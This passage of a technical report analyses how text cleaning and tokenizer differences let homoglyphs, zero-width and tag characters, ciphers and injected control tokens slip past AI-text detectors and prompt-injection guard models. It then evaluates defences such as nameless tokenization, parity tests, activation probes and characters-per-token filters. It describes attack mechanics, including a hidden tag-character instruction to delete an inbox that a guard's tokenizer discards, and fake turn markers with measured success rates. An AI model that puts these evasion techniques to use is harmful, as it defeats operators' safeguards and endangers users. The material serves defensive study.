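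When the detector was trained on raw data, cleaning the input reduced detection by 0.09 to 0.24 points in nine of the twelve groups. This was worthwhile because cleaning also raised detection by about 11 points for homoglyphs and 23 points for zero-width spaces.

Training on raw text should also help if the cleaning step misses some homoglyphs, because the classifier has seen similar texts. Mady and colleagues did not test this case. Their table of look-alikes seems to have covered every substitution in the test, since detection of homoglyph texts exactly matched detection of unaltered ones. An operator cannot count on full coverage, because Shill and Nandi's table missed many substitutions in DetectRL.

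Developers can still use normalized text to find related versions of an article. They can then keep all the raw versions but put them together in either the training data or the validation data. Otherwise the classifier may be trained on an article and validated on an altered copy of it.

### How strong the evidence is

Normalizing the training data removed the attack examples but also left about 35% fewer RAID texts to learn from. A better control would delete the same number of texts at random from the raw corpus.

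Still, the smaller corpus is unlikely to explain the large gap. If it were the main cause, detection of unaltered texts should also have fallen sharply, but with raw input it was only 1.9 points lower after training on cleaned data than after training on raw data. More data also helped little. When Mady and colleagues trained their best version on the full public part of RAID, with roughly six times as many attack examples, its TPR at 1% FPR rose by 0.55 points, while its detection rate on MAGE, another collection, fell by 3.42 points.

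The smaller differences are more likely to be due to chance, because each version comes from a single training run. When the researchers trained one configuration with three random seeds (numbers that set the random choices in training), its TPR at 1% FPR varied by 10.68 points. This measure is unstable because it depends on the highest-scoring human texts, and each domain in the hidden test has only 200 human articles. Across five seeds of an earlier version, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.75 points.

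The researchers argue that this variation matters less for their main comparisons because those used the same source corpus and seed, but they did not repeat the comparisons to check. The 14.30-point advantage of raw training on raw input is larger than the spread between seeds, and the differences for the two attacks are far larger. The 2.05-point advantage on normalized input could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that raw training is better when the cleaning at inference works perfectly.

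Comparisons between raw and normalized input are more reliable because they use the same trained classifier. Differences between training runs therefore cannot have caused the 15.04-point gain from normalizing the input, although the size of the gain might differ in another run.

Mady and colleagues also trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, but only on raw text and with normalized input, so the evidence about cleaning the training data comes from DeBERTa alone. The detection rates do not measure how often the attacks would lead to false accusations against human writers, as in Shill and Nandi's tests.

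### Why other collections showed no difference

The researchers also tested the four versions without handcrafted features on MAGE and on two test sets from HC3 Plus, a collection of human and ChatGPT writing. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of human texts and the share of machine texts that a detector classifies correctly. They set each threshold in advance.

| Training text | Text at inference | Average balanced accuracy |
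|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 93.55% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 93.35% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.17% |
| Raw | Normalized | 93.14% |

The version that failed on RAID has the highest average on these collections, and the version that did best on RAID has the lowest, but the differences are too small to matter. These collections contain no homoglyph or zero-width attacks, so normalization changes almost nothing. Each trained classifier's AUROC was the same to four decimal places with raw and normalized input.

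A developer who tested only on these collections would have had no reason to reject the version that misses 99% of texts with zero-width spaces. To catch this failure, the test set has to include altered texts that have not been cleaned.

### Handcrafted features

The other four versions of the detector combined DeBERTa's output with 30 measurements of the text, chosen from a list of 62, such as punctuation, sentence length and repetition. The same team had reported in an earlier paper, *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), that such features substantially improved detection on unfamiliar data. The best system in that paper, a smaller DeBERTa model with features, reached 85.9% balanced accuracy on the M4 dataset, compared with 79.6% for BERT without features. The two systems used different models, so the features may not account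 for the whole difference.

In the new experiment, the features lowered the overall TPR at 1% FPR in all four combinations, by 0.14 to 7.07 points. The worst result was for poetry. With normalized text at both stages, the detector caught 87.9% of machine-written poems without the features and 38.1% with them. The researchers suggest that the features don't work on poetry because its surface statistics, such as sentence length and punctuation, differ too much from those of prose.

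Among the other collections, the features reduced detection by 23.4 points on SemEval-2024 but raised it by about three points on M4GT-Bench. The earlier system had trained only on HC3 Plus, so the features may have given it information that the larger corpus now provides, but neither study tested this.

When the classifier was trained on normalized text but given raw input, the features raised detection of homoglyph texts from 11.0% to 32.8% and of zero-width texts from 1.1% to 10.9%. Unusual characters change measurements such as the variety of characters in a text, which probably helped the classifier detect the attacks. But these features describe writing style, so they are a poor substitute for features that measure tampering directly.

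### When cleaning the training data is justified

Raw training data can also contain misleading clues. Dugan and colleagues noticed that the machine-written recipes in RAID had numbered steps and the human ones did not. A classifier could use the numbering to tell them apart without learning anything else about machine writing. After they removed the most obvious clues, a RoBERTa classifier's score fell from 92.67 to 89.67.

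*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, the study of Kazakh detectors, therefore normalizes both human and machine texts before training. It standardizes quotation marks and deletes zero-width characters, among other steps, so that classifiers cannot rely on formatting. It also excludes 60 machine texts in which a word mixed Cyrillic with another script, 38 of them from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Excluding these texts makes the test fairer, but it also removes a real pattern in that model's output from the data.

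A developer can remove misleading formatting and still keep attack examples by applying the same alterations to human and machine texts. Zero-width characters then occur in both groups, so the classifier cannot use them to identify machine writing.

### Other languages

All the data in *DeBERTa-ConPara* were English, and its cleaning procedure would damage text in many other languages. For example, the Kazakh word "ай" (moon) consists of two Cyrillic letters. The procedure would replace the first with a Latin a and remove the mark above the second, leaving "aи". Cleaning would therefore create the mixture of scripts that a manipulation detector is designed to detect.

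For Kazakh, the replacement has to go the other way, from Latin look-alikes to Cyrillic letters. The Kazakh study keeps Latin look-alikes in its standard texts, because human writers use them too, and converts them to Cyrillic in a separate test. A service that accepts several languages would need to identify a text's language before choosing a replacement table, and heavy use of look-alikes could make that harder.

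## When the guard model and the language model read different tokens

Most of the cleaning steps described so far are ones that a developer added to a pipeline. But many tokenizers also clean text before splitting it into tokens, so a guard model can lose evidence even when the pipeline passes it the raw text. DeBERTa's tokenizer, for example, probably discards extra spaces.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes a widely used tokenizer library, calls the cleaning component a normalizer. Its *Components* describes the normalizer as an optional part of a tokenizer. The normalizer's settings come with the model's files, so an operator who downloads a guard model may never look at them.

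### Three families of tokenizer

BERT is an older language model that developers still adapt into small, fast classifiers. According to the source code for *tokenizers 0.22.2* on docs.rs, the normalizer for its uncased version first deletes control and format characters and turns all white space into ordinary spaces. It then puts spaces around Chinese characters, converts the text to NFD, deletes the accents and lowercases what is left. Deleting the accents also removes variation selectors, because the step removes every character in the Unicode category of nonspacing marks.

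An operator cannot simply turn this cleaning off. According to Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, uncased models such as bert-base-uncased require lowercasing. Their vocabularies contain no capitalized words, so without lowercasing the tokenizer would replace every capitalized word with the unknown token, a single placeholder for anything it cannot represent.

SentencePiece is a tokenizer that Kudo and Richardson (2018) designed at Google to work on raw sentences in any language. Its default normalization rule, nmt_nfkc, is a variant of NFKC with extra rules for spaces. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* also lists versions that convert capitals to lowercase and an "identity" option that changes nothing. To predict what SentencePiece will delete, an operator therefore needs to know which rule the model uses, and can check this in the model file.

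Kudo and Richardson call their design lossless, but the guarantee starts only after the cleaning:

Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text)

For example, if the input contains a full-width A, decoding the tokens gives an ordinary A. Hugging Face's version of the extra rules, in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1*, also turns the zero-width space into an ordinary space. Neither these rules nor NFKC changes tag characters.

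Byte-level tokenizers start from the bytes of the text. A byte has 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that includes all of them can represent any input. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* notes that such a tokenizer needs no unknown token, and OpenAI describes the encoding method in its tiktoken library as "reversible and lossless". Developers can still normalize text before byte-level tokenization, as the Qwen developers do with NFC.

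### One word through three tokenizers

Another odd spelling of "Canapé" has a capital C, a zero-width space after the n, a full-width a (U+FF41) as the second a, an é stored as one code point, and an invisible tag character at the end. It has six visible letters, eight code points and 16 bytes in UTF-8. The table shows how three tokenizers process it, the last being the one OpenAI uses for GPT-4o.

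| Feature | bert-base-uncased | SentencePiece with nmt_nfkc | o200k_base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital C | Becomes c | Kept | Kept |
| Accent | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Full-width a | Survives cleaning | Becomes an ordinary a | Kept |
| Zero-width space | Deleted | Becomes an ordinary space | Kept |
| Tag character | Deleted | Survives cleaning | Kept |
| Code points after cleaning | 6 | 8 | 8 |

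A character that survives the cleaning may still not reach the model. BERT's tokenizer builds words from pieces in its vocabulary, and if it has no piece for one character, it replaces the whole word with the unknown token. If bert-base-uncased has no entry for the full-width a, the guard receives none of the letters in a word that a person can read easily. SentencePiece may likewise turn the tag character into an unknown token, which would preserve its position but not its identity. SentencePiece also splits the word into "Can" and "apé", because the invisible character has become a real space.

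### A BERT guard in front of a byte-level model

Suppose the email assistant from AWS's example uses a byte-level language model, and its operator has put a guard built on bert-base-uncased in front of it. Both receive the same raw email, which contains an instruction to delete the inbox, written in tag characters. The guard's tokenizer deletes the instruction, but the language model's tokenizer keeps it. This has the same effect as stripping the tag characters from only the guard's copy of the email, but it is harder to notice because a log of the two inputs would contain identical text.

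More training would not fix this guard. Suppose the operator trains it on 500 harmless emails and a copy of each with hidden instructions added, labeled as an attack. After tokenization, each copy is identical to its original, so the guard receives the same tokens twice, once labeled harmless and once labeled as an attack. At best, it can learn from these examples that each email has a 50% chance of being an attack, which could cause false alarms on ordinary email.

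The opposite pairing causes a different problem. A byte-level guard might receive a forbidden word in full-width letters, which are rare in its training data, while a SentencePiece model behind it receives the ordinary spelling. The guard's input still contains the evidence of tampering, but a guard trained to judge the meaning of a text may not recognize the word.

Two models can also respond differently to the same text when neither tokenizer cleans it, because they may split it into tokens at different places. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that a model's safety training can fail to carry over when the same bytes are split in an unfamiliar way.

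*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared how corrupted text affects different models. All the models degraded along the same curve when whole words were corrupted, but the curve depended on the tokenizer when characters were corrupted. The differences between language models were fairly small, since the average of the other models' curves predicted a new model's behaviour with a mean error of 3.5%. The researchers still conclude that a model that must withstand a particular kind of corruption "cannot simply inherit another model's curve". An operator therefore has to test the guard and the language model separately.

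### User text that becomes a control token

A chat system surrounds each message with control tokens, which mark structure, such as where the user's turn begins or a tool's output ends, instead of representing words. The strings that produce these tokens are public for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most tokenizers check the text against a table of these strings before splitting the rest. If a user types such a string, or a retrieved document contains it, the tokenizer may produce a real control token.

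Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 popular chat tokenizers and found that text in a user message could produce a control token in every one. Developers often recommend a setting called split_special_tokens, which makes the tokenizer treat control strings as ordinary text. With this setting on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still vulnerable, including 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers but none of those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The setting covers only tokens that the model's publisher has registered as "special", and many publishers leave out the markers for tool calls and reasoning.

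*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found a similar gap in a separate survey of 400 popular models. In 255 of them (64%), text could still produce at least one tool marker despite the setting.

A guard from a different model family may tokenize the language model's control string as ordinary text. The guard then receives an odd-looking phrase in angle brackets, while the language model receives a token that it has learned to treat as the start of a tool's output.

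### How normalization can undo a filter

Even if a developer deletes control strings from a message before tokenizing it, the tokenizer's own cleaning can create a new one, just as lowercasing the Kelvin sign created "kitten". Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* gives a harmless example. A developer has added "yesterday" to the table of a tokenizer that lowercases its input, so the sentence "I saw a lion Yesterday" produces the added token. A case-sensitive filter for "yesterday" would not have deleted "Yesterday" beforehand.

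This depends on whether the tokenizer is set to look for an added token in the original or the normalized text. By default, it searches the original text for tokens registered as special and the normalized text for the others. The tool and reasoning markers that split_special_tokens misses are often not registered as special, so they are also the most exposed to this problem, unless the publisher has changed the default.

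Normalization can also undo a filter that replaces text. One filter that Yang and colleagues tested swaps the characters in control strings for full-width look-alikes. This worked on their five models, but a tokenizer that applies NFKC would turn the full-width characters back into ordinary ones, which could restore the control string.

### How nameless tokenization works

Yang and colleagues remove the link between the strings and the control tokens instead of searching for the strings. They use two routes into the same vocabulary:

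1. They copy the tokenizer and empty the table of added tokens. All message content goes through this copy, which can produce ordinary tokens but no longer has any way to produce a control token.
2. They fill in the chat template with placeholders where the messages will go. Any control string in the result must have come from the template, so the program writes the corresponding token number directly.
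3. They join the remaining template text to the messages in the longest possible stretches and pass them through the copied tokenizer. Cutting the text into shorter pieces could change how words split at the edges.

If E(t) is the set of tokens that the copied tokenizer produces from a text t, and C is the set of control tokens, then

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t

The guarantee covers text that the tokenizer's normalizer has changed. Lowercasing or NFKC may still turn a disguised string into an exact control string, but that string now produces ordinary tokens.

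The researchers tested this with 16,415 control strings, which they had altered by changing the case, inserting spaces or zero-width characters, using full-width letters, or applying one of the four normalization forms. Without a defence, 27.3% of the strings produced a control token, compared with 5.1% with split_special_tokens and 0.0% with nameless tokenization. The 27.3% depends heavily on the mix of alterations. Control strings are mostly plain ASCII, which the normalization forms leave unchanged, so some of the "altered" strings were probably identical to the originals.

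The string filters also blocked all 16,415, so this test does not show that nameless tokenization is safer than a filter. It did preserve content better in the tests. The researchers asked models 200 questions about blocks of text that contained control strings, such as a log that the model had to copy exactly. The models answered 59.9% correctly with nameless tokenization, about 24% when a filter masked or replaced the strings, and 2.2% when it deleted them. With no defence they answered 8.5% correctly, because a model that copies a control string may produce the token that ends its own answer. On ordinary tasks, nameless tokenization gave the models the same tokens as before.

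### What it does to attacks

Removing the control tokens did not stop most injected instructions. The table shows how often five models followed the same instruction when different text introduced it. The system prompt described the task but did not warn the models about instructions in the user's message.

| Text before the instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
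| None | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled control strings | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Fake user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Fake system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Fake tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Text that resembled a turn boundary was nearly as effective as a real boundary. The fake system turn succeeded more often under nameless tokenization because the same text was now inside the user's turn. The improvement for fake tool results came almost entirely from one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. Only two of the five templates had a tool role to imitate.

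Nameless tokenization helped more when the system prompt included an instruction to treat the user's message as data. On Ministral-3-8B, that instruction alone stopped every plain injection, but attacks that used a fake user turn still succeeded 99.0% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization reduced that to 23.3%. The method is therefore most useful to an operator who includes such an instruction and controls the software that assembles the prompt. It gave no further protection to a model that other researchers had trained to separate instructions from data, because that training already stopped nearly every attack. The training also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks by 11.4 percentage points.

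### Making the guard and the language model agree

Operators have several ways to reduce the mismatch between a guard and the model it protects.

| Remedy | Does the guard receive the language model's tokens? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One tokenizer for both | Yes, if both run with the same settings | A guard trained on that vocabulary |
| Parity tests | Not necessarily, but the tests reveal differences | Access to both tokenizers as deployed |
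| A hardened guard | No | Special tokenization or training against known tricks |
| An activation-based classifier | It receives the results of processing them | Access to the language model's internals |

Sharing a tokenizer solves the email assistant's problem, since anything the guard's tokenizer deletes is also missing from the language model's input. But the operator may have to replace the guard whenever the language model changes vocabulary. Also, if the shared tokenizer deletes format characters, the guard cannot report that someone tried to hide an instruction.

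A parity test runs a set of short strings, each with one unusual feature, through both tokenizers. If the models share a vocabulary, the test can compare token IDs. Otherwise it can decode the tokens and check which features survived. It should fail whenever the language model's tokenizer keeps something that the guard's tokenizer loses. With bert-base-uncased as the guard and o200k_base for the language model, "Canapé" would fail on the capital, the accent, the zero-width space and the tag character. Such tests are easy to write with SentencePiece, which has a command that prints the normalized text, or with Hugging Face's library, which records which original characters each token came from.

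The test has to use the software that will run in production. The Qwen models' configuration specifies NFC, and *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, all common programs for running models, apply it but llama.cpp and ollama do not. An é stored as two code points would therefore reach the same model in different forms, depending on the program.

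Imitating another tokenizer's cleaning is also risky. SentencePiece implements only part of NFKC, so running full NFKC on the guard's copy could still produce different text than SentencePiece does in rare cases.

A developer can instead harden the guard against particular tricks. Meta's model card for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small guard models, describes tokenization designed to resist added white space and fragmented tokens. Such a guard can recognize an attack with odd spacing, but its tokenization deliberately differs from the language model's. A parity test will report the spaces as a difference, which the operator has to record as intended. Hardening against spaces does not show that the guard handles tag characters or homoglyphs, which need separate tests.

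### Classifiers that read the language model's activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to judge the text. It has no tokenizer, so its input always comes from the tokens that the language model received. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the language model computes the activations anyway.

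In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

The probes' main weakness was input unlike their training data, especially long documents. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token document score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.005. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest score (still 5 in this example) or the highest average over a short window. This improved detection in long texts, but multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) remained difficult.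 Attackers who adapt to a defence can still get past guard models and probes, and the new designs did not significantly reduce their success.

Newer systems also check the model's answer as it appears. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token and can flag harm in the middle of a response.

A probe has its own version of the parity problem, because it works only on the kind of activations it was trained on. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes, stores the layer and token position with each trained probe so that the deployed probe reads activations from the same place in the model. In its example, a probe trained in about four minutes on a laptop separated toxic from harmless comments with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, well below what an operator would want from a filter used alone. A company that uses a language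 model through an outside provider usually cannot read its activations, so the provider has to supply the probe.

### The same tokens can still lead to the wrong verdict

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tests whether detectors apply the rule they are supposed to enforce. In one example, a company has kept personal data for 400 days under a rule that requires deletion within 90. A guard model correctly flagged the violation, but it also flagged the same case after the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or removed it.

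Some of the guards never receive the rule. Another guard does receive it, and identified the relevant clause correctly 91% to 95% of the time. Yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for one that allowed the conduct. Its tokenizer had delivered the rule intact, but the guard had learned to respond to the scenario.

The researchers' own probe had the same fault, although it read the activations of the model it was monitoring. They built it from ten pairs of compliant and violating texts per source. It reached an AUROC of 0.952 on cases like those used to build it, but averaged 0.728 on new collections, the same as a simple word-counting model. Most of these experiments used a language model with only one billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

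Only step-by-step reasoning by a language model avoided the fault, and that is too expensive to run on every message. Kramár and colleagues reduced the cost by using the probe alone for clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. However, cases that the probe misclassifies with high confidence never reach the second model. If the second model comes from a different family than the model it protects, it also uses a different tokenizer, so the operator has to include it in the parity tests.

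## Using the difference between raw and normalized text as evidence

Disguised text usually takes more tokens than ordinary text of the same length and changes more when a program cleans it. Researchers have built a detector on each effect. Both need the raw text, because an earlier cleaning step can remove the difference they measure.

### Counting characters per token

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. Common English words end up as single tokens. Enciphered words rarely occur in the collection, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces.

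*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) turns this into a filter. It divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. In the paper's example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer. After a Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens.

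613 / 128 ≈ 4.8

613 / 294 ≈ 2.1

The threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so the filter flags only the enciphered version. The filter adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenize the prompt anyway, and it doesn't need a list of known ciphers.

The researchers took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and disguised each in five ways: a Caesar cipher, base64, binary code, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. They tested the tokenizers of Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and overall accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, did not clearly separate disguised prompts from ordinary ones on its own.

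They chose each threshold using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy. This probably matters little, because each threshold is a single number fitted to about 120,000 texts. A bigger problem is that five-sixths of those texts were disguised, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms.

The separate results for each disguise allow a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the disguises and 99.4% for reversed text. The identical figures suggest that nearly all of those errors were the same ordinary prompts. If so, the 0.4% error rate, about 160 of 39,632 texts, means that about 0.8% of ordinary prompts were wrongly flagged. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would raise about 8,000 false alarms.

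Averaging over a whole message can also hide a short disguised passage. If an attacker adds 60 enciphered characters to 600 characters of ordinary English, the message would take about 154 tokens at the rates in the example and average 4.3 characters per token, well above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking the average within a sliding window of, for example, five tokens. They illustrate this with one message but give no false-positive rate. Short ordinary words could cause many false alarms. For example, "I am. It is" has 11 characters and probably takes five tokens, an average of 2.2.

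### Where the ratio is low for harmless reasons

Chinese and Arabic prompts also have few characters per token, so the filter cannot easily distinguish them from disguised English. To address this, Zychlinski and Kainan also run GPT-2's tokenizer, decode each of its tokens separately, and add up the lengths of the results. The total equals the prompt's length for ordinary English but is larger for Chinese, because GPT-2 often splits one Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one meaningless character. The three-character greeting 你好吗 takes six tokens, so the total is at least twice the original length.

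An operator can use this second ratio to exempt Chinese and Arabic from the filter. But exempting every prompt with a ratio above 1 would be too broad, because a single Chinese character could exempt a long English prompt. The researchers did not examine disguised Chinese or Arabic because they lacked evidence that such attacks succeed.

Code and reference numbers can also have low ratios of characters to tokens. *CASHEWS* (2026), which describes a tool that prepares source code for malware detection, compares "Hello World", which has 11 characters in two tokens, with "_0x50e6", which has seven characters in six tokens, or about 1.2 characters per token. Random-looking strings such as serial numbers and file hashes probably split into short tokens too.

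Even a correctly identified encoding may be harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes safety filters for AI agents, pairs risky requests with similar harmless ones. In one pair, the harmless request is to decode and display a base64 message that reads "Hello World", and the risky one is to decode and execute a hidden instruction. A characters-per-token filter may flag both, and only a detector that reads the decoded text can tell them apart.

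### How earlier cleaning silences the filter

Zychlinski and Kainan did not test their filter on text that another component had already cleaned, but we can infer the likely result from how the filter works. In their version of leetspeak, "the best hotels" becomes "7h3 8357 h07315". Suppose an earlier step turns the digits back into letters to help a keyword rule. The digit 1 can stand for either i or l, so a simple substitution table may restore the last word as "hoteis". The token counts below are assumptions.

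| Text that reaches the filter | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token | Flagged at 2.92? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7h3 8357 h07315 | 15 | 9 | 1.7 | Yes |
| the best hoteis | 15 | 5 | 3.0 | No |
| the best hotels | 15 | 3 | 5.0 | No |

Cleaning the text returns the ratio to normal, even if it restores the original wording imperfectly, so the filter doesn't flag it. If the keyword rule has no entry for the request either, no part of the system reports that the user disguised it.

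Some real filters do restore such text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence for systems that connect language models to outside tools. The defence's first layer converts leetspeak and homoglyphs to ordinary letters and decodes base64, ROT13 (a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13) and other encodings. A characters-per-token filter that received only the converted text would miss several of the disguises it was built to find. However, the layer also keeps the original text as one of the four versions it checks against its 93 patterns, so an added filter could run on that version.

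The ratios before and after cleaning would be more informative together than either alone. The ratio for leetspeak rises sharply when a program restores the letters. Chinese text has a low ratio in both versions, because replacing digits with letters leaves it almost unchanged.

### From comparing predictions to comparing texts

Researchers used a similar comparison for images before they applied it to text. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a way to detect images that someone has subtly altered to fool a classifier. A program simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and the classifier then scores both versions. If the predictions differ greatly, someone has probably tampered with the image. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the formula, in which g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns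 to image x:

score = |g(x) − g(squeeze(x))|₁

The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences. If the classifier gives an image a 90% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a dog, but 20% and 80% after simplification, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The researchers warned that using only the prediction for the simplified image could give attackers new opportunities.

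Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, compared texts instead of predictions. Their AI-text detector uses a method called Perturbation-Invariant Feature Engineering (PIFE), which has three steps:

1. It normalizes the raw text X to produce a standard version, N(X).
2. It calculates five measures of how much the two versions differ.
3. It gives a classifier the raw text together with the five measures.

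The researchers train the classifier only to predict whether a human or an AI wrote the text, so it has to learn what a large difference between the raw and normalized text implies.

Suppose the raw text is "Claim your free prize" with a Cyrillic а in the first word, a zero-width space inside "free" and the digit 1 in place of the i in "prize". Normalization that restores the ordinary spelling makes three edits, replacing the а and the 1 and deleting the zero-width space. The table shows the five measures, counting only ordinary spaces as word breaks.

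| Measure | Definition | Value in the example | Value for identical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | Fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other | 3 | 0 |
| Word error rate | The same count for whole words, divided by the number of words in the reference text | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | Distinct words in both texts, divided by distinct words in either | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 1 |
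| BLEU | Overlap in short word sequences, usually of one to four words | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | How closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, where a model has computed each list to represent a text's meaning | Depends on the model | 1 |

The alterations affect only three of 22 characters but three of four words, so the word-based measures change much more than the edit distance. BLEU is zero because the two versions share no two-word sequence.

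PIFE has the same weakness as the characters-per-token filter. If another component has already normalized the text, normalizing it again usually changes nothing:

N(N(X)) = N(X)

The Levenshtein distance is then zero and the cosine similarity is one, no matter how heavily the attacker disguised the original text. As with random capitals, no later detector can recover the lost evidence.

### What PIFE achieved

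Teja and colleagues compared PIFE with ordinary adversarial training, which adds altered AI texts to the training data. Both detectors used ModernBERT, a language model suited to classification. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR for some of the 21 attacks and mixtures of attacks.

| Attack on the text | Adversarial training | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Homoglyphs | 43.5% | 92.1% |
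| Mixed character-level attacks | 59.3% | 91.2% |
| Synonyms | 69.6% | 91.5% |
| Mixed word-level attacks | 53.3% | 88.7% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Mixed sentence-level attacks | 48.8% | 82.6% |

The researchers emphasize the last row. Sentence-level attacks include paraphrasing, changing tenses, and reordering, splitting, or joining sentences. They conclude that PIFE neutralizes the most sophisticated attacks, but the experiment does not support a claim that strong.

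The threshold depends on very few human texts. The data contained 1,087 human articles and 13 AI versions of each, or 14,131 AI versions in all. The researchers used 70% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. That leaves about 109 human articles in the test set, so a 1% false-positive rate means about one wrongly flagged article. If a detector wrongly flags one of 109 articles, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. One unusual article could also move the threshold and change the detection rate a lot.

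This uncertainty probably does not explain the whole gap. At a 5% FPR, which allows about five false alarms, PIFE still caught 91.2% of the texts with mixed sentence-level attacks, compared with 65.4% for adversarial training. Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.974 against 0.921. But the researchers do not report repeated training runs, and in the earlier experiments with DeBERTa, the TPR at 1% FPR varied by more than ten points between runs.

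The way Teja and colleagues divided the data may also have made their test too easy. In *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite each human news article from a summary. They kept another 272 human articles and the matching AI versions for testing. Teja and colleagues instead shuffled the 1,087 released articles and their AI versions before splitting them, so the test and training sets probably contain different versions of the same stories. This could raise the scores of both detectors.

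### Did the detector learn that altered means AI?

The altered texts that Teja and colleagues describe adding to the training data were all AI-written, while the human texts were unaltered. If they trained PIFE on the same data, a large difference between the raw and normalized versions nearly always meant that a training text was AI-written. The classifier could then do well by detecting alterations, without learning anything about authorship.

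Some of the results fit this explanation. Before adversarial training, ModernBERT caught 94.3% of unaltered AI texts. PIFE caught 99.9% of AI texts with invisible characters and 97.6% of AI texts with deleted characters. These attacks are meant to hide AI writing, but they seem to have made it easier to detect. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers do not report how well PIFE detects unaltered texts.

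The PIFE paper says the attacks were applied to the entire corpus, but does not make clear whether false positives were measured on altered human texts. If they were measured only on the originals, PIFE could flag a person's article because it contains invisible characters, and the reported results would not show it. A two-sided test, like Shill and Nandi's, would reveal such errors.

Bevendorff and colleagues had already tested 43 detection systems on the held-back articles after replacing 15% of the characters with look-alikes, either in the machine texts alone or in both the human and machine texts. The systems had to pick the human text from each pair. This was slightly easier when both texts were altered than when only the machine text was, but still much harder than when neither was. With both altered, both would differ greatly from their normalized versions, so PIFE's measures would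 probably help much less.

Tests that alter only one class of text are still common. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for evaluating AI-text detectors, alters only machine texts to keep the human texts undistorted. A detector that measures alterations can then separate the two classes almost entirely by whether a text was altered.

Shill and Nandi point out that the experiment also does not report how much normalization would help without the difference measures. Normalization alone might account for much of the gain against homoglyphs.

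### Why would normalization reveal a paraphrase?

PIFE could work for homoglyphs because normalization replaces the unusual letters and the measures register the change. A paraphrase normally contains ordinary words in ordinary characters, so normalization should leave it unchanged and produce the same measures as for an unaltered text.

Shill and Nandi's measurements support this. They scored each altered text by how much its three-character sequences overlapped with those of its source, where 1 means complete overlap. Cleaning barely changed the scores, which stayed at 0.504 for paraphrased texts and went from 0.689 to 0.688 for texts with synonyms swapped in.

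Teja and colleagues do not list their normalization steps, so their procedure may do more than clean characters. If it corrected grammar or replaced rare words, it could change a paraphrase. But it would also change human writing, and they do not report the average differences for human, AI and paraphrased texts.

Paraphrasing software may also leave its own traces. Creanga and Dinu found that paraphrasing with a Mistral model increased the variety of words and made AI texts easier for their detector to catch. In Shill and Nandi's tests, paraphrasing with DIPPER raised the AUROC of five of nine detectors, although all nine caught fewer AI texts at a threshold set for 1% FPR. Such traces could help a detector trained on paraphrases, but they do not explain why PIFE did so much better than another detector also trained on paraphrases.

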